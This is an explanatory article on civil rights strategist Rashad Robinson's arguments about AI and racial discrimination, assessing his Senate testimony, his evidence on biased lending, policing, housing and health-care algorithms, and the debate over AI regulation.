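# Rashad Robinson on AI, racial justice and AI regulation

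## Who is Rashad Robinson, and what has he said about AI?

Rashad Robinson is an American civil rights campaigner. From 2011 to 2024 he led Color Of Change, a racial justice organisation that works mainly online, and he now writes and speaks as an independent political strategist. AI is a small part of his work. Since late 2023 he has argued that AI systems can repeat and deepen discrimination against Black Americans, and that the United States needs enforceable civil rights rules for them. He does not oppose the technology. Robinson (2023) told senators in *Statement to the United States Senate Insight Forum on Artificial Intelligence* that AI could help uncover bias as well as entrench it, and in 2026 he wrote that the country should be "leading in AI".

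Robinson came to AI as an organiser. He managed advocacy and programmes at GLAAD, which campaigns over how the media portray LGBTQ people, before becoming executive director of Color Of Change in 2011. The group's *ColorOfChange.org announces Rashad Robinson as new Executive Director* gave 2 May as the day he would take over from James Rucker. He later held the title of president.

### Color Of Change and how it campaigns

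Color Of Change grew out of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. During a televised fundraiser for the victims, the musician Kanye West said that President George W. Bush did not care about Black people. Robinson recalled in Lowery and Robinson (2021), a podcast conversation with Brian Lowery, a professor at Stanford's business school, that the organisation's founders then emailed about a thousand people to say West was right. By Robinson's count, about 1.7 million people were taking action with the organisation before the 2020 protests, and about 7.2 million afterwards. He used "action-takers" and "members" for the same people, so these figures are better read as reach than as standing membership.

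Robinson's organisation, Color Of Change, usually starts a campaign in private. Its staff take a demand to a company or politician, who has a reason to answer because a public campaign may follow. In 2016 the group wanted Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign to return donations linked to private prisons. It showed Clinton's staff two draft emails addressed to Color Of Change members, one praising her for returning the money and one attacking her for keeping it, and told them to choose which would go out that week. They chose the first and returned the money. Color Of Change also pressed Pepsi to stop sponsoring the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which it was fighting over voter ID and "stand your ground" laws. It prepared an advertisement showing Pepsi trying to stop Aunt Jemima, the pancake-brand character, from voting. Robinson did not want to run it, and Pepsi left ALEC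 before he had to decide. Robinson is the source for both explanations of why the other side gave way.

Two other practices are relevant to his later dealings with technology companies. Color Of Change takes no direct money from corporations because, Robinson said, a company has to respond differently when it knows $100,000 won't make the organisation go away. The organisation also tries to turn sudden public anger into longer campaigns for new rules. After Sandra Bland died in a Texas jail, where she was held on $5,000 bail, it first called for justice for her and then moved its supporters towards bail reform. Robinson thought starting with bail reform would have asked too much of grieving people, but that stopping at Bland's case would have left the bail system unchanged.

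### Technology campaigns before 2023

Facebook was the main target. Before the 2020 election, Robinson pressed the company for real rules on election and voter suppression posts that would bind Donald Trump as well as other politicians, according to a New York Times interview excerpted in Election Law Blog's *NYT interview with Rashad Robinson*. Color Of Change bought advertisements aimed at Facebook employees and co-led Stop Hate for Profit, a boycott by more than 1,000 companies. Color Of Change's *Advancing Equity and Reimagining Technology* credits the boycott with forcing Facebook to release its final civil rights audit and promise to create the position of vice president of civil rights.

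That is the organisation's own interpretation of cause and effect, but the company did fill the post. Roy Austin, who held it, has since left the company and written *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (Austin, 2026), which assesses Mark Zuckerberg's published vision for AI.

Robinson also worked on disinformation, which is false information that people spread to deceive. In 2021 he co-chaired the Aspen Institute's Commission on Information Disorder with the journalist Katie Couric and Chris Krebs, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency.

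### Presence and power

These campaigns reflect a distinction between presence and power that Robinson has drawn for years and that gave his 2026 book, *From Presence to Power*, its title. He uses "presence" to mean visibility, such as a topic that trends on social media, a front-page story or a rally of thousands. He told Lowery that power is "the ability to change the rules". He includes unwritten rules, such as which characters a television network is willing to show. In the book's opening, reprinted in AALBC's *From Presence to Power* (2026), Robinson warns that visibility can make people feel powerful when they are not.

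Robinson's leading example is Hurricane Katrina. The disaster received a great deal of public attention, including a celebrity concert that raised millions of dollars. But most coverage treated the flood as a natural event, and Robinson objects that this hid a series of decisions. He writes that Louisiana officials had documented a need for $27 million in hurricane preparation and response funds, while Bush proposed $4 million and Congress settled on about $5.7 million. People who see only a misfortune give to charity, while those who see a decision can ask who made it and what that person stood to lose. In Katrina the answer was nothing, since "no one was nervous about disappointing Black people", as he said in Lowery and Robinson.

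This is why incentives matter so much to him when he discusses AI. For example, a lender might lose nothing when its software turns away Black applicants who could repay. A newspaper story may embarrass the lender for a week, but a law that makes the refusals expensive changes what the lender wants from its software. Robinson ended his Senate statement by asking senators to deal with the "power imbalances and incentive structures" that drive harm, and not just to talk about the harm.

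He thinks about activists' own tools in the same way. He likes to tell how the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights group of the 1960s, installed a long-distance telephone line to bypass local operators in the South, many of whom, he said, answered to white supremacist organisations and intercepted information. The line helped because the group already had demands and an analysis of who held power. Without those, he said, "they could have had Twitter and it wouldn't have helped them".

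The two ideas overlap more in practice than the slogan suggests. The Clinton campaign gave way because a hostile email to a very large list would have hurt the candidate, so the leverage in that case came from the threat of visibility. Lowery raised a harder problem, which is that people seem to find ways around each new rule. American schools remain deeply segregated although the law forbids segregation, and the wealth gap between Black and white families has grown. Robinson said that he did not yet know how to navigate the problem and that his side was "still learning and building". The same problem applies to any AI law, which will change little unless some agency has the staff and authority to enforce it.

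### Since leaving the presidency

The exact day Robinson left Color Of Change is unclear. He was still president on 23 July 2024, when Color Of Change (2024) named Portia Allen-Kyle managing director. Wikipedia's *Rashad Robinson* says he resigned in 2024, citing a 16 October report in the news outlet Prism. Native Son's *Rashad Robinson*, a profile from the same period, said he left for new work on "narrative, culture, and power". By 23 February 2025, Allen-Kyle was issuing statements as interim executive director (Color Of Change, 2025). Nadine Smith, previously head of Equality Florida, became the permanent successor on 12 January 2026, according to Black PR Wire's *Nationally Renowned Civil Rights Leader Joins Color Of Change as New President*.

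Robinson has since worked under his own name. RiverheadLocal (2026) described him in June 2026 as a national social-change strategist. His book came out on 28 July. Shortly before, in the interview *Losing More Than We're Winning* (TPT, 2026), he discussed why progressives struggle to turn public support into lasting victories. He also writes a newsletter, *How We Win*. Robinson's *'Freedom Table' With Rashad Robinson* (2026), on NewsOne, a news site for Black readers, presents his conversation about power with the organisers Alicia Garza and LaTosha Brown. The Nation's *Rashad Robinson* (2019), an author page the magazine has kept up to date, lists an article of 20 August 2026 against the proposed merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. There he compares media consolidation to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side, and his complaint is again about who gets to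 set the rules.

### Five terms

Robinson's remarks on AI concern two kinds of software. *Generative AI* produces text, images, audio or video on request; ChatGPT is the best-known example. A *predictive system* scores or ranks people or places. A bank may use one to decide on a loan, a police department to choose where to patrol and a landlord to pick tenants. Someone whom a predictive system rates badly may lose a flat or a job without learning that software was involved. People can see or hear what generative AI produces, though they may not know that a machine made it.

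*Algorithmic bias* means systematically worse results for one group, caused by a system's data, its target or its use. The data may record earlier discrimination, which the software learns as a pattern. The target, meaning the quantity the system predicts, may be a poor substitute for what its owner wants to know. For example, an employer looking for good workers may buy software that finds people who resemble the employer's past hires. A score that works tolerably for one purpose can do damage when an institution uses it for another. All of this can happen even if the software has no information about race. In How We Win's *What AI Regulation and Voting Rights Have in Common*, Robinson describes hiring tools that filter applicants by name, zip code or school, and he calls these details "proxies for race, class, and disability".

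A *deepfake* is a realistic but fabricated image, recording or video of a person or event, made with AI. It becomes disinformation when someone passes it off as real to mislead people, so a plainly labelled parody doesn't count.

*Self-regulation* means rules that companies set and enforce for themselves, without legal penalties. The civil rights post at Facebook fits this definition. Facebook created it under pressure from outside campaigners, but no law required the company to keep the post or follow the advice of whoever held it.

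### What he has said about AI, in order of date

Four texts carry Robinson's own views on AI.

- 8 November 2023: the Senate statement. Robinson wrote it for the sixth of the Senate AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings at which senators heard invited experts; the sixth dealt with privacy and liability. It covers bias in criminal justice, lending, housing and health care, and it asks Congress for legislation.
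- August 2024: an interview in the Guardian. Its subject is AI and Black voters in an election year.
- Around May 2026: an opinion article for NewsOne, "Unregulated AI Technology Hurts Black America More Than it Helps". Robinson attacks a White House plan for preemption, that is, for federal policy that would override state AI laws.
- Probably late May 2026: the newsletter on AI regulation and voting rights. He argues that the federal government is weakening protection in both fields and then stopping others from rebuilding it.

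The newsletter has no calendar date, but it advertises the book as forthcoming and reports on a voting rights rally in Montgomery, Alabama, the previous Saturday. The copy of the opinion article on the website of Kiss Richmond, a radio station, has no byline, but Robinson identifies the article as his in the newsletter and repeats its central demand, that federal policy should be "a floor, not a ceiling".

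He wrote the Senate statement as president of Color Of Change, and in much of it he speaks for the organisation. He uses "we" throughout, and one heading introduces the organisation's values on AI, so the statement can fairly be read as both his position and his employer's. He speaks only for himself in the 2026 texts.

Other documents are the organisation's alone, and readers could most easily mistake the Black Tech Agenda for Robinson's own work. Color Of Change published a first version of this policy programme in 2022 and an expanded one, *Advancing Equity and Reimagining Technology*, in 2024. The expanded version names Nasser Eledroos as the person who led its research and writing. Allen-Kyle signed the foreword as interim executive director, and Robinson appears only in a list of thirteen people given special thanks. The agenda also covers matters that his own texts on AI do not, such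 as rural broadband and electronic waste, so quoting it as his would credit him with a much fuller technology programme than he has set out himself. The organisation's petitions are likewise evidence of what Color Of Change wanted and not Robinson's own words, although he was its president for some of them.

Nearly all the examples in the Senate statement are predictive systems or other decision-making software. Although it dates from late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, the statement never uses the term "generative AI", and ChatGPT appears only in the web address of a footnote supporting a passage on AI's harm to the environment. The statement does not discuss elections, and Robinson's recorded comments on deepfakes and voters begin with the Guardian interview nine months later.

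The senators met their guests behind closed doors, and Robinson's spoken remarks at the forum are also not public. His written statement presents the case he brought, but it does not show how he answered questions, whether the technology executives or other guests challenged his examples, or whether he conceded any points.

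## How does he say AI harms Black Americans, and do his examples hold up?

In his Senate statement, Robinson focuses mainly on the institutions that use AI. He told senators that the technology could help expose discrimination, but that institutions might be tempted to use it just to become more efficient. If their decisions are already biased, he argued, this could embed the bias "even deeper in our society". For example, a bank that unfairly turns away Black applicants can turn away more of them once software decides in seconds, and the refusals may look more objective because a machine produced them.

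His examples come from criminal justice, lending, housing and health care, and nearly all involve predictive systems. He also mentions employment in the statement but gives no example. His general argument holds up well, and the health care case is strong evidence for it. Several of his other sources document racial gaps but don't show that AI caused them.

### Policing

Predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it. Robinson objects that the records describe what the police did, so the software may "merely echo the actions of police".

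Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of drug offences. A police department sends 20 patrols to the first and 10 to the second, and each patrol finds one offence a week. After a week, the records show 20 offences in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. Software that learns from these records will rate the first neighbourhood as having twice as much crime. If the department divides its patrols according to the ratings, it will send 20 and 10 again, and the next week's records will seem to confirm the ratings. If it favours the higher-rated neighbourhood more heavily, it might send 25 and 5, and that neighbourhood will then appear to have five times as much crime, even though nobody in either place has changed their behaviour.

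This feedback loop is strongest for offences that police find by looking for them, such as drug possession. Burglary victims often call the police regardless of where officers patrol, so burglary records depend less on earlier deployment, though people who distrust the police may not call. Robinson does not make this distinction, and it matters for deciding which uses of the software are most dangerous.

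Taking race out of the data doesn't solve the problem. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out in a 2020 Nature essay that even a person's number of previous offences can reflect past racial bias in policing. They add that a more accurate model would not resolve many of the ethical concerns about predictive policing. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the essay for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

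Robinson's own evidence here is thin. He cites an article in JSTOR Daily, an online magazine, and names no city, product or measured effect. He explains convincingly how the harm can happen, but not how often it does or how large it is.

### Mortgages

Robinson told senators that "a more detailed investigation in 2019" found lenders more likely to reject people of color than white people with similar finances. The data was from 2019, but The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published the investigation in August 2021. The Associated Press also distributed it, according to The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*, and Robinson cites the AP version.

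*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes how the reporters analyzed about 2.4 million applications for conventional home loans, which the government does not insure. They compared similar applicants using a regression with 17 variables, including income, loan size, property value and the share of income going to debt. The odds of refusal were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for comparable white applicants, and 2.5 times as high in Chicago. These odds ratios are somewhat larger than the corresponding ratios of probabilities.

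Robinson described the finding fairly, but it is weak evidence about AI. Automated underwriting systems recommend whether to approve a loan, but lenders can override them, and the public data don't include the recommendations. The reporters therefore could not tell whether the software or a person was responsible for the gap.

The data also lacked credit scores, which the government withholds for privacy reasons. Lenders mainly objected to this omission. In its *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association called the work "clearly biased in its premise" and complained that it left out government-backed loans, which many borrowers with low scores use. All seven lenders with the widest gaps told The Markup that they follow the law. One of them, Fairway, said its own analysis controlled for credit and found no significant racial disparities.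 Martinez replied that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had found higher denial rates for people of colour even at the same credit score.

Better data have since shown the objection was largely right. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential federal records from 2018 and 2019 that include both credit scores and the software's recommendations. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Once the economists accounted for the recommendations, credit scores, debts and other risks, a gap of about 2 percentage points remained. They think factors missing from these records, such as an applicant's savings, explain part of it. In the version published in the Journal of Finance in 2025, they again put the unexplained gaps for minority applicants at 1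 to 2 points.

This evidence greatly weakens the claim that lenders treat equally qualified people differently, but it doesn't refute Robinson's broader argument. The government's underwriting software cannot use race, yet it recommends approval less often for Black applicants, who on average have credit scores more than 40 points lower and borrow more relative to what they own. Bhutta and colleagues accept that these differences come partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market, so software can pass on an old disadvantage even when it applies the same rules to everyone. But they also conclude that tougher fair-lending enforcement could do little to narrow the gap, and that better credit histories might do more. This is a difficulty for Robinson, who puts a lot of weight on enforcement.

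Robinson wrote that an "AI-based mortgage lending system" charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more, and that online and in-person lending showed similar bias, citing a magazine article and a university blog. The research behind the claim is probably *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), which compared groups of lenders rather than testing a particular AI system. It estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million a year more in interest than other borrowers of equal risk. Online lenders had similar racial gaps to other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored mortgage companies, and smaller gaps on some federally insured loans. Online lending did not remove the gaps, but these results are not evidence that it made prices less fair.

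The size of the pricing gap is also in dispute. Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained differences of only one or two hundredths of a percentage point in 2018 and 2019, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan.

Robinson's other lending figure is a mistake, because it measures neither racial disparities nor AI. He wrote that nearly 10% of banks would "need to improve" under a new retail-lending test, and that this showed a racial gap in homeownership. The test was part of new rules under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law meant to make banks serve poorer areas. Mondaq's *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger* traces the estimate to Federal Reserve Governor Bowman, who contrasted it with the 1% of banks that had the rating under the old rules. The increase therefore reflects a stricter test. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Overview of the Community Reinvestment Act Final Rule*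 (2023) describes the needs of low- and moderate-income communities, and Kromrei's *Redlining Regulation To Remain Race-Neutral* (2023) reports that the rules would not take race into account.

### Renting and home values

The housing part of the statement begins with reports on the gap in homeownership between white families and families of colour, in New York and nationally, but Robinson does not connect them to any software. He then says, without a footnote, that algorithms worsen bias in home appraisals. US regulators shared this concern. Axios (2024) reported that the CFPB had begun writing rules against algorithmic bias in home valuations, though this doesn't show how much bias there was.

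His example of tenant screening holds up better. Landlords buy background reports on applicants, and some reports include a score or a recommendation. Robinson objects that people who can afford the rent lose homes because of "opaque past information". A report can contain errors, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone with the same name, or information that is true but misleading, such as an eviction case that the tenant won. The applicant may never see the report, and so have no chance to correct it before the flat goes to someone else.

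In January 2024, two months after Robinson's statement, the CFPB advised that background reports, including those on tenants, must not contain false, incomplete or old information, Axios noted. The advice supports his worry about bad records, but neither it nor Robinson, who gives no figures, establishes a racial gap. Such a gap is plausible wherever Black applicants are more likely to have an eviction filing or an arrest on file, for the same reason as in policing.

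Robinson says that some algorithms inflate prices, citing ProPublica's reporting on YieldStar, a RealPage product that recommends rents to landlords. This example is better understood as market power with unequal effects than as algorithmic bias in the strict sense. Landlords using such software could charge every tenant in a building the same excessive rent and still hurt Black Americans more, because they are less likely to own their homes. To show this, Robinson would need to establish how far the software raises rents above what landlords would otherwise charge and who lives in the affected buildings, and he does neither.

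### Health care

The two health studies Robinson describes are almost certainly the same one. He writes that "a study in 2019" found that Black patients had to be much sicker than white patients to get the same care, and that "another study" showed that an algorithm gave too few Black patients extra help. For the second claim he cites Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), a news story whose only reference is a paper that had just appeared in Science. That paper also matches his description of the first study.

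*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined software that helps hospitals choose patients for special care programmes. These programmes offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. Because they are expensive, hospitals want to pick the patients who need them most. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores at or above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

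The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, that year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

Cost is a poor measure of illness when people have unequal access to care. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and worse treatment by doctors. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to have the same predicted cost, and so the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

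In the study's best-known figures, Black patients made up 17.7% of the group flagged automatically and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The second figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The simulation used information about patients' actual health that no hospital would have in advance, so a corrected program would not achieve 46.5% in practice.

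A more realistic test was to train new models on the same kind of data with different targets. The table gives the results for the top 3% of patients under each model.

| What the model predicts | Black share of top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
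| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from cost to illness raised the share of patients who were Black from 14.1% to 26.7%. The new model was better at identifying sick patients but, as expected, worse at identifying high-cost ones.

Doctors, who were working from a list that the software had already shaped, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. This matters because people often propose human review as a safeguard.

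Robinson gets the direction of the finding right but misstates the statistic. He says the algorithm gave extra care to "only a small percentage of Black patients", but 17.7% is the share of flagged patients who were Black. He also says hospitals used it to decide who "needed care", but they used it to decide who should get additional help.

Obermeyer and colleagues write that the software's maker repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed it. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. In public, however, a spokesperson for the company, Optum, said the study "grossly mischaracterized" a cost-prediction tool because one health system had used it incorrectly, according to Massive Science.

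Optum's defence has some merit, since the program did predict cost accurately. But the researchers describe using such scores to find patients in need as standard across the industry, and an accurate prediction of cost is little help to a hospital that bought the score for that purpose. The episode supports Robinson's view that how an institution uses software matters as much as the code.

It also shows that some algorithmic bias is easy to fix once someone looks for it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for finding such problems in health data. The paper revisits the choice between cost and illness, and reports that AEquity could identify the least biased target from a sample of just 1,024 patients.

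### Can AI help find bias?

Robinson also suggests using AI to study patterns in policing, including the language officers use, to reduce brutality and other civil rights violations. A department could, for example, search thousands of recorded traffic stops for officers who speak more harshly to Black drivers. He cites an article from the online magazine Level but reports no trial in which this kind of analysis reduced violence.

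The proposal faces a version of his own objection to predictive policing. If the software learns from complaints or officers' written reports, it will miss misconduct that nobody recorded. Body-camera footage would be a better source, although an officer may be able to turn the camera off. Even a reliable warning helps only if a police chief acts on it, and that depends on incentives.

The health study gives him better support than his own example does. The researchers found a bias that affected decisions about many patients, traced its cause and tested a fix. They could do this because they had the software's inputs, predictions and target, which outside researchers rarely get.

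### Generative models

The statement's examples predate the wide use of generative AI for decisions about people. Generative AI is now less distinct from the systems in those examples, because a lender can give a loan application to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ask whether to approve it.

Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* summarises an experiment in which researchers took real loan applications, changed the applicant's race and credit score, and asked models from three leading companies for a decision and an interest rate. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. The gaps were largest for people with low credit scores and for riskier loans, and they appeared across several generations of models.

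This experiment is stronger evidence of unequal treatment by AI than any of Robinson's mortgage citations, because only the applicant's stated race differed within each comparison. But it tested the AI's recommendations and doesn't show that lenders were making real decisions this way.

The same researchers found that simply telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the racial gap in approvals and significantly reduced the gap in interest rates. That instruction would not have helped in the hospital case, where the software never saw race and the error lay in what it was designed to predict. It also works only if the lender includes it and checks the results. Newer models may behave differently with or without the instruction, so a lender would need to repeat the test on whichever model it plans to use.

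Generative AI can also cause harm by producing racist material on request. Color Of Change's *Stop AI From Exploiting Civil Rights Leaders* is a petition about Sora 2, a video generator OpenAI released in autumn 2025. The organisation objects to fabricated videos that mock Black women over food benefits and to altered speeches by dead civil rights leaders. It wants OpenAI to block such content before the system generates it, set up an independent civil rights council with power to audit updates, and permanently suspend users who try to make racist videos. The undated petition does not mention Robinson, who had left Color Of Change before Sora 2 came out, so these demands are the organisation's rather than his.

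The complaint differs from those in the Senate statement because the people requesting the videos often intend the insult. A model could treat every user equally and still produce insulting videos. Color Of Change says the videos drew millions of views and helped justify cuts to food assistance, but the petition includes no viewing data and no evidence that the videos influenced the cuts.

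## What did he ask Congress to do, and why did he distrust self-regulation?

Robinson asked Congress for enforceable laws against racial discrimination by AI, and for the money and authority to apply them. Congress has passed none of the four bills he named. Since January 2025, the federal government has dropped some of the protections that existed when he made the request, and the White House has tried to stop states from writing their own.

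He made the request at the sixth Senate AI Insight Forum, on the afternoon of 8 November 2023. Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich hosted it with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside an hour for privacy and an hour for liability, or legal responsibility for harm caused by AI. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, lists sixteen guests, including the heads of the dating company Match Group, a technology trade association, a trial lawyers' group and a retail workers' union, along with academics and digital rights campaigners. The two hours allowed each guest less than eight minutes on average, even without counting the time the senators spoke.

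According to Miller, most guests agreed that AI legislation should include privacy rules. The discussion of liability was largely about Section 230, a law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Miller's list of the issues discussed does not include racial discrimination, the main subject of Robinson's written statement.

### His demands

Robinson's proposals centred on explainability, the degree to which people can find out why a system gave a particular result. He wrote that AI "should not be a black box", because people need to understand a system to detect its bias. Federal law already makes lenders give rejected applicants specific reasons. Applicants need those reasons to correct mistakes, such as a debt the lender counted twice.

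But explaining single decisions won't expose every bias. In the hospital study, the patient's expected costs explained each score, and researchers could see the bias only when they compared thousands of patients. Robinson's goal therefore requires testing across groups as well as explanations for individuals. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, offered a more precise rule at the seventh forum. She told Miller that the law should forbid black-box models in high-stakes decisions if someone can build an equally accurate model that people can interpret.

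Robinson also wanted people to be able to demand information about the AI systems that affect them. He compared this to the contents listed on food packaging and the emissions figures shown beside a new car's price. Labels are most useful to people who can choose another product, and a tenant doesn't choose the landlord's screening software. A label could still help a hospital decide which software to buy, or help a journalist investigate it. The label would have to be based on a standard test, as emissions figures are, but Robinson did not propose one.

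His most demanding request was that institutions use AI in areas such as policing, housing and health care only once "stringent anti-discrimination safeguards are firmly established". Taken literally, this would have suspended many systems already in use in 2023. He did not define the safeguards or say who should approve them. Representative Yvette Clarke later tried to turn a similar idea into a procedure in her *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, which has one section on discrimination and another on evaluations before deployment and impact assessments afterwards.

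Robinson made two other requests in less detail. He wanted environmental rules for companies that train large AI systems, and argued that places without clean air and water should get these first, but he proposed no limits on energy or water use. He also wanted civil rights groups and other public organisations to work with elected officials on AI policy, but he did not say whether they should have a vote, seats on an advisory body or just a right to be heard.

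President Biden had signed an executive order on AI nine days earlier. Robinson called it "a positive step" but urged Congress to put the order's protections into law, with "clear enforcement mechanisms and dedicated resources". A president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law.

### The four bills

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is the bill closest to his argument. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to require companies to assess the effects of automated systems that make or support important decisions. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports the bill, says it covers areas including employment, finances, health care and housing.

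The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have set national limits on how companies collect and use personal data, and barred them from using it to discriminate by race. A House committee approved it overwhelmingly in 2022, with support from both parties. But the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, before Robinson asked senators to enact it. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, another guest at the forum, told Miller he hoped someone would reintroduce it.

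The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop government agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of where someone has been, but they can sometimes avoid this by buying location data from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information.

The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in July 2023, would create a federal commission to oversee large online platforms. The biggest would need a licence, which they could lose for serious and repeated violations. It is the only one of the four bills that would create a new regulator, but the commission would not cover every lender or landlord that uses AI.

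Robinson did not explain why he chose these bills or match them to his demands. None of them would have dealt with the environmental effects of AI training.

### Why cars?

Robinson did not expect companies to make AI fair out of goodwill. He told senators that in the car industry "safety isn't a result of benevolence", and credited it to laws that hold manufacturers accountable. He repeated the comparison in his August 2024 Guardian interview, and complained that there is no body that recalls technology the way regulators recall dangerous cars.

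The history of seat belts supports him. Some American carmakers offered them in the 1950s, usually as an optional extra. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set car safety standards, and new cars had to have belts from 1968.

AI companies can have even weaker reasons to act on their own. Suppose a firm sells tenant-screening software that wrongly rejects many Black applicants. The software harms those applicants, but the firm's customer is the landlord, who will usually find another tenant. If the firm spends money on fixing the problem, it could lose business to a cheaper competitor. A law that applies to both firms removes that disadvantage.

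Companies sometimes fix problems without a legal order. The maker of the hospital software, for example, worked with the researchers on a correction. But outside researchers had to find the problem first, and nothing required the company to cooperate.

Robinson's remark about recalls is too broad, because a US regulator had already overseen a large software recall. In February 2023, Tesla recalled more than 360,000 vehicles with its "Full Self-Driving" software, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said "may cause crashes" (Fortune, 2023). Tesla disputed the findings and could fix the software with a remote update, but a second Fortune article (2023) explained that NHTSA still had to supervise and approve the recall. Selling affected cars before that approval would have been illegal.

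The FTC also did something close to a recall in December 2023, when it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It alleged the system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and was more likely to do so in stores in Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and the algorithms it had developed from them. Robinson is right that no agency does this routinely for AI. NHTSA could act because Tesla's software was in a car, and the FTC had to rely on a general consumer protection law.

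The comparison is also limited because biased software is harder to detect than a car crash, which people notice and the police usually record. An applicant who is refused a flat because of a biased score may never learn the reason, and one refusal is weak evidence of whether the software is biased. An AI regulator would need companies to collect and share data before it could identify many defects.

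Engineers can also agree on how quickly a car should stop, but people disagree about what makes a score fair. The hospital and mortgage software each treated Black and white people alike by one measure and left Black people worse off by another. A regulator would have to decide which measure to use. Some AI would also be hard to recall, because a company can update software on its own servers but can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

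American car law is a weak precedent for Robinson's demand for safeguards before use. Carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve the models before sale. Drug regulation is a better precedent, since a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

### Objections to new AI laws

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued at the fifth forum, on elections, that much of the necessary law already exists. She told Miller that existing regulations "did not disappear" when AI arrived. She was talking about people using AI to do things that are already illegal, such as voter intimidation, but the argument also applies to housing and lending. A landlord may not reject tenants for being Black, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Even Lewis, who wanted a new digital regulator,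 thought civil rights law could deal with some cases, including biased facial recognition. The Rite Aid case also supports Huddleston's argument.

Damon Hewitt, who led the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, disagreed with Huddleston at the same forum. He called AI a "force multiplier" for discrimination and wanted companies to test their tools before and after deployment. His proposal answers part of her argument, because a ban on discrimination does little for people who can't tell that it has happened, and existing law often leaves them to find the evidence. Mandatory testing would shift that work to the companies, which have the data.

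Daniel Castro, vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was a guest at the same forum as Robinson. He was more worried about badly designed liability. In his *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "Privacy and Liability"*, he warned that fears about new technologies tend to be exaggerated and that lawmakers could overreact. But he did not oppose liability in general, and wrote that it gives businesses a reason to develop safer products, which is close to Robinson's view of incentives.

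Castro objected specifically to making AI services liable for things that almost identical services may do freely. For example, Section 230 protects a search engine that shows a defamatory snippet from someone else's website. If the search engine uses AI to summarise the same website, it might lose that protection and face expensive lawsuits. His objection barely applies to a biased loan or tenant score, because civil rights law already covers lenders and landlords that don't use AI.

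Castro and Robinson might disagree more over who should be liable. Castro would hold the operator, the organisation that deploys a system, responsible rather than the developer of the underlying model, because the operator knows how it is using the system. In the hospital case, the hospital would be responsible, even though the developer had chosen to predict cost and could correct the software for all its customers at once. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that most guests favoured a more flexible principle, under which liability falls on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. That suits this case better, since both the hospital and the developer could have done something to prevent the harm. Robinson's statement does not say how he would divide responsibility.

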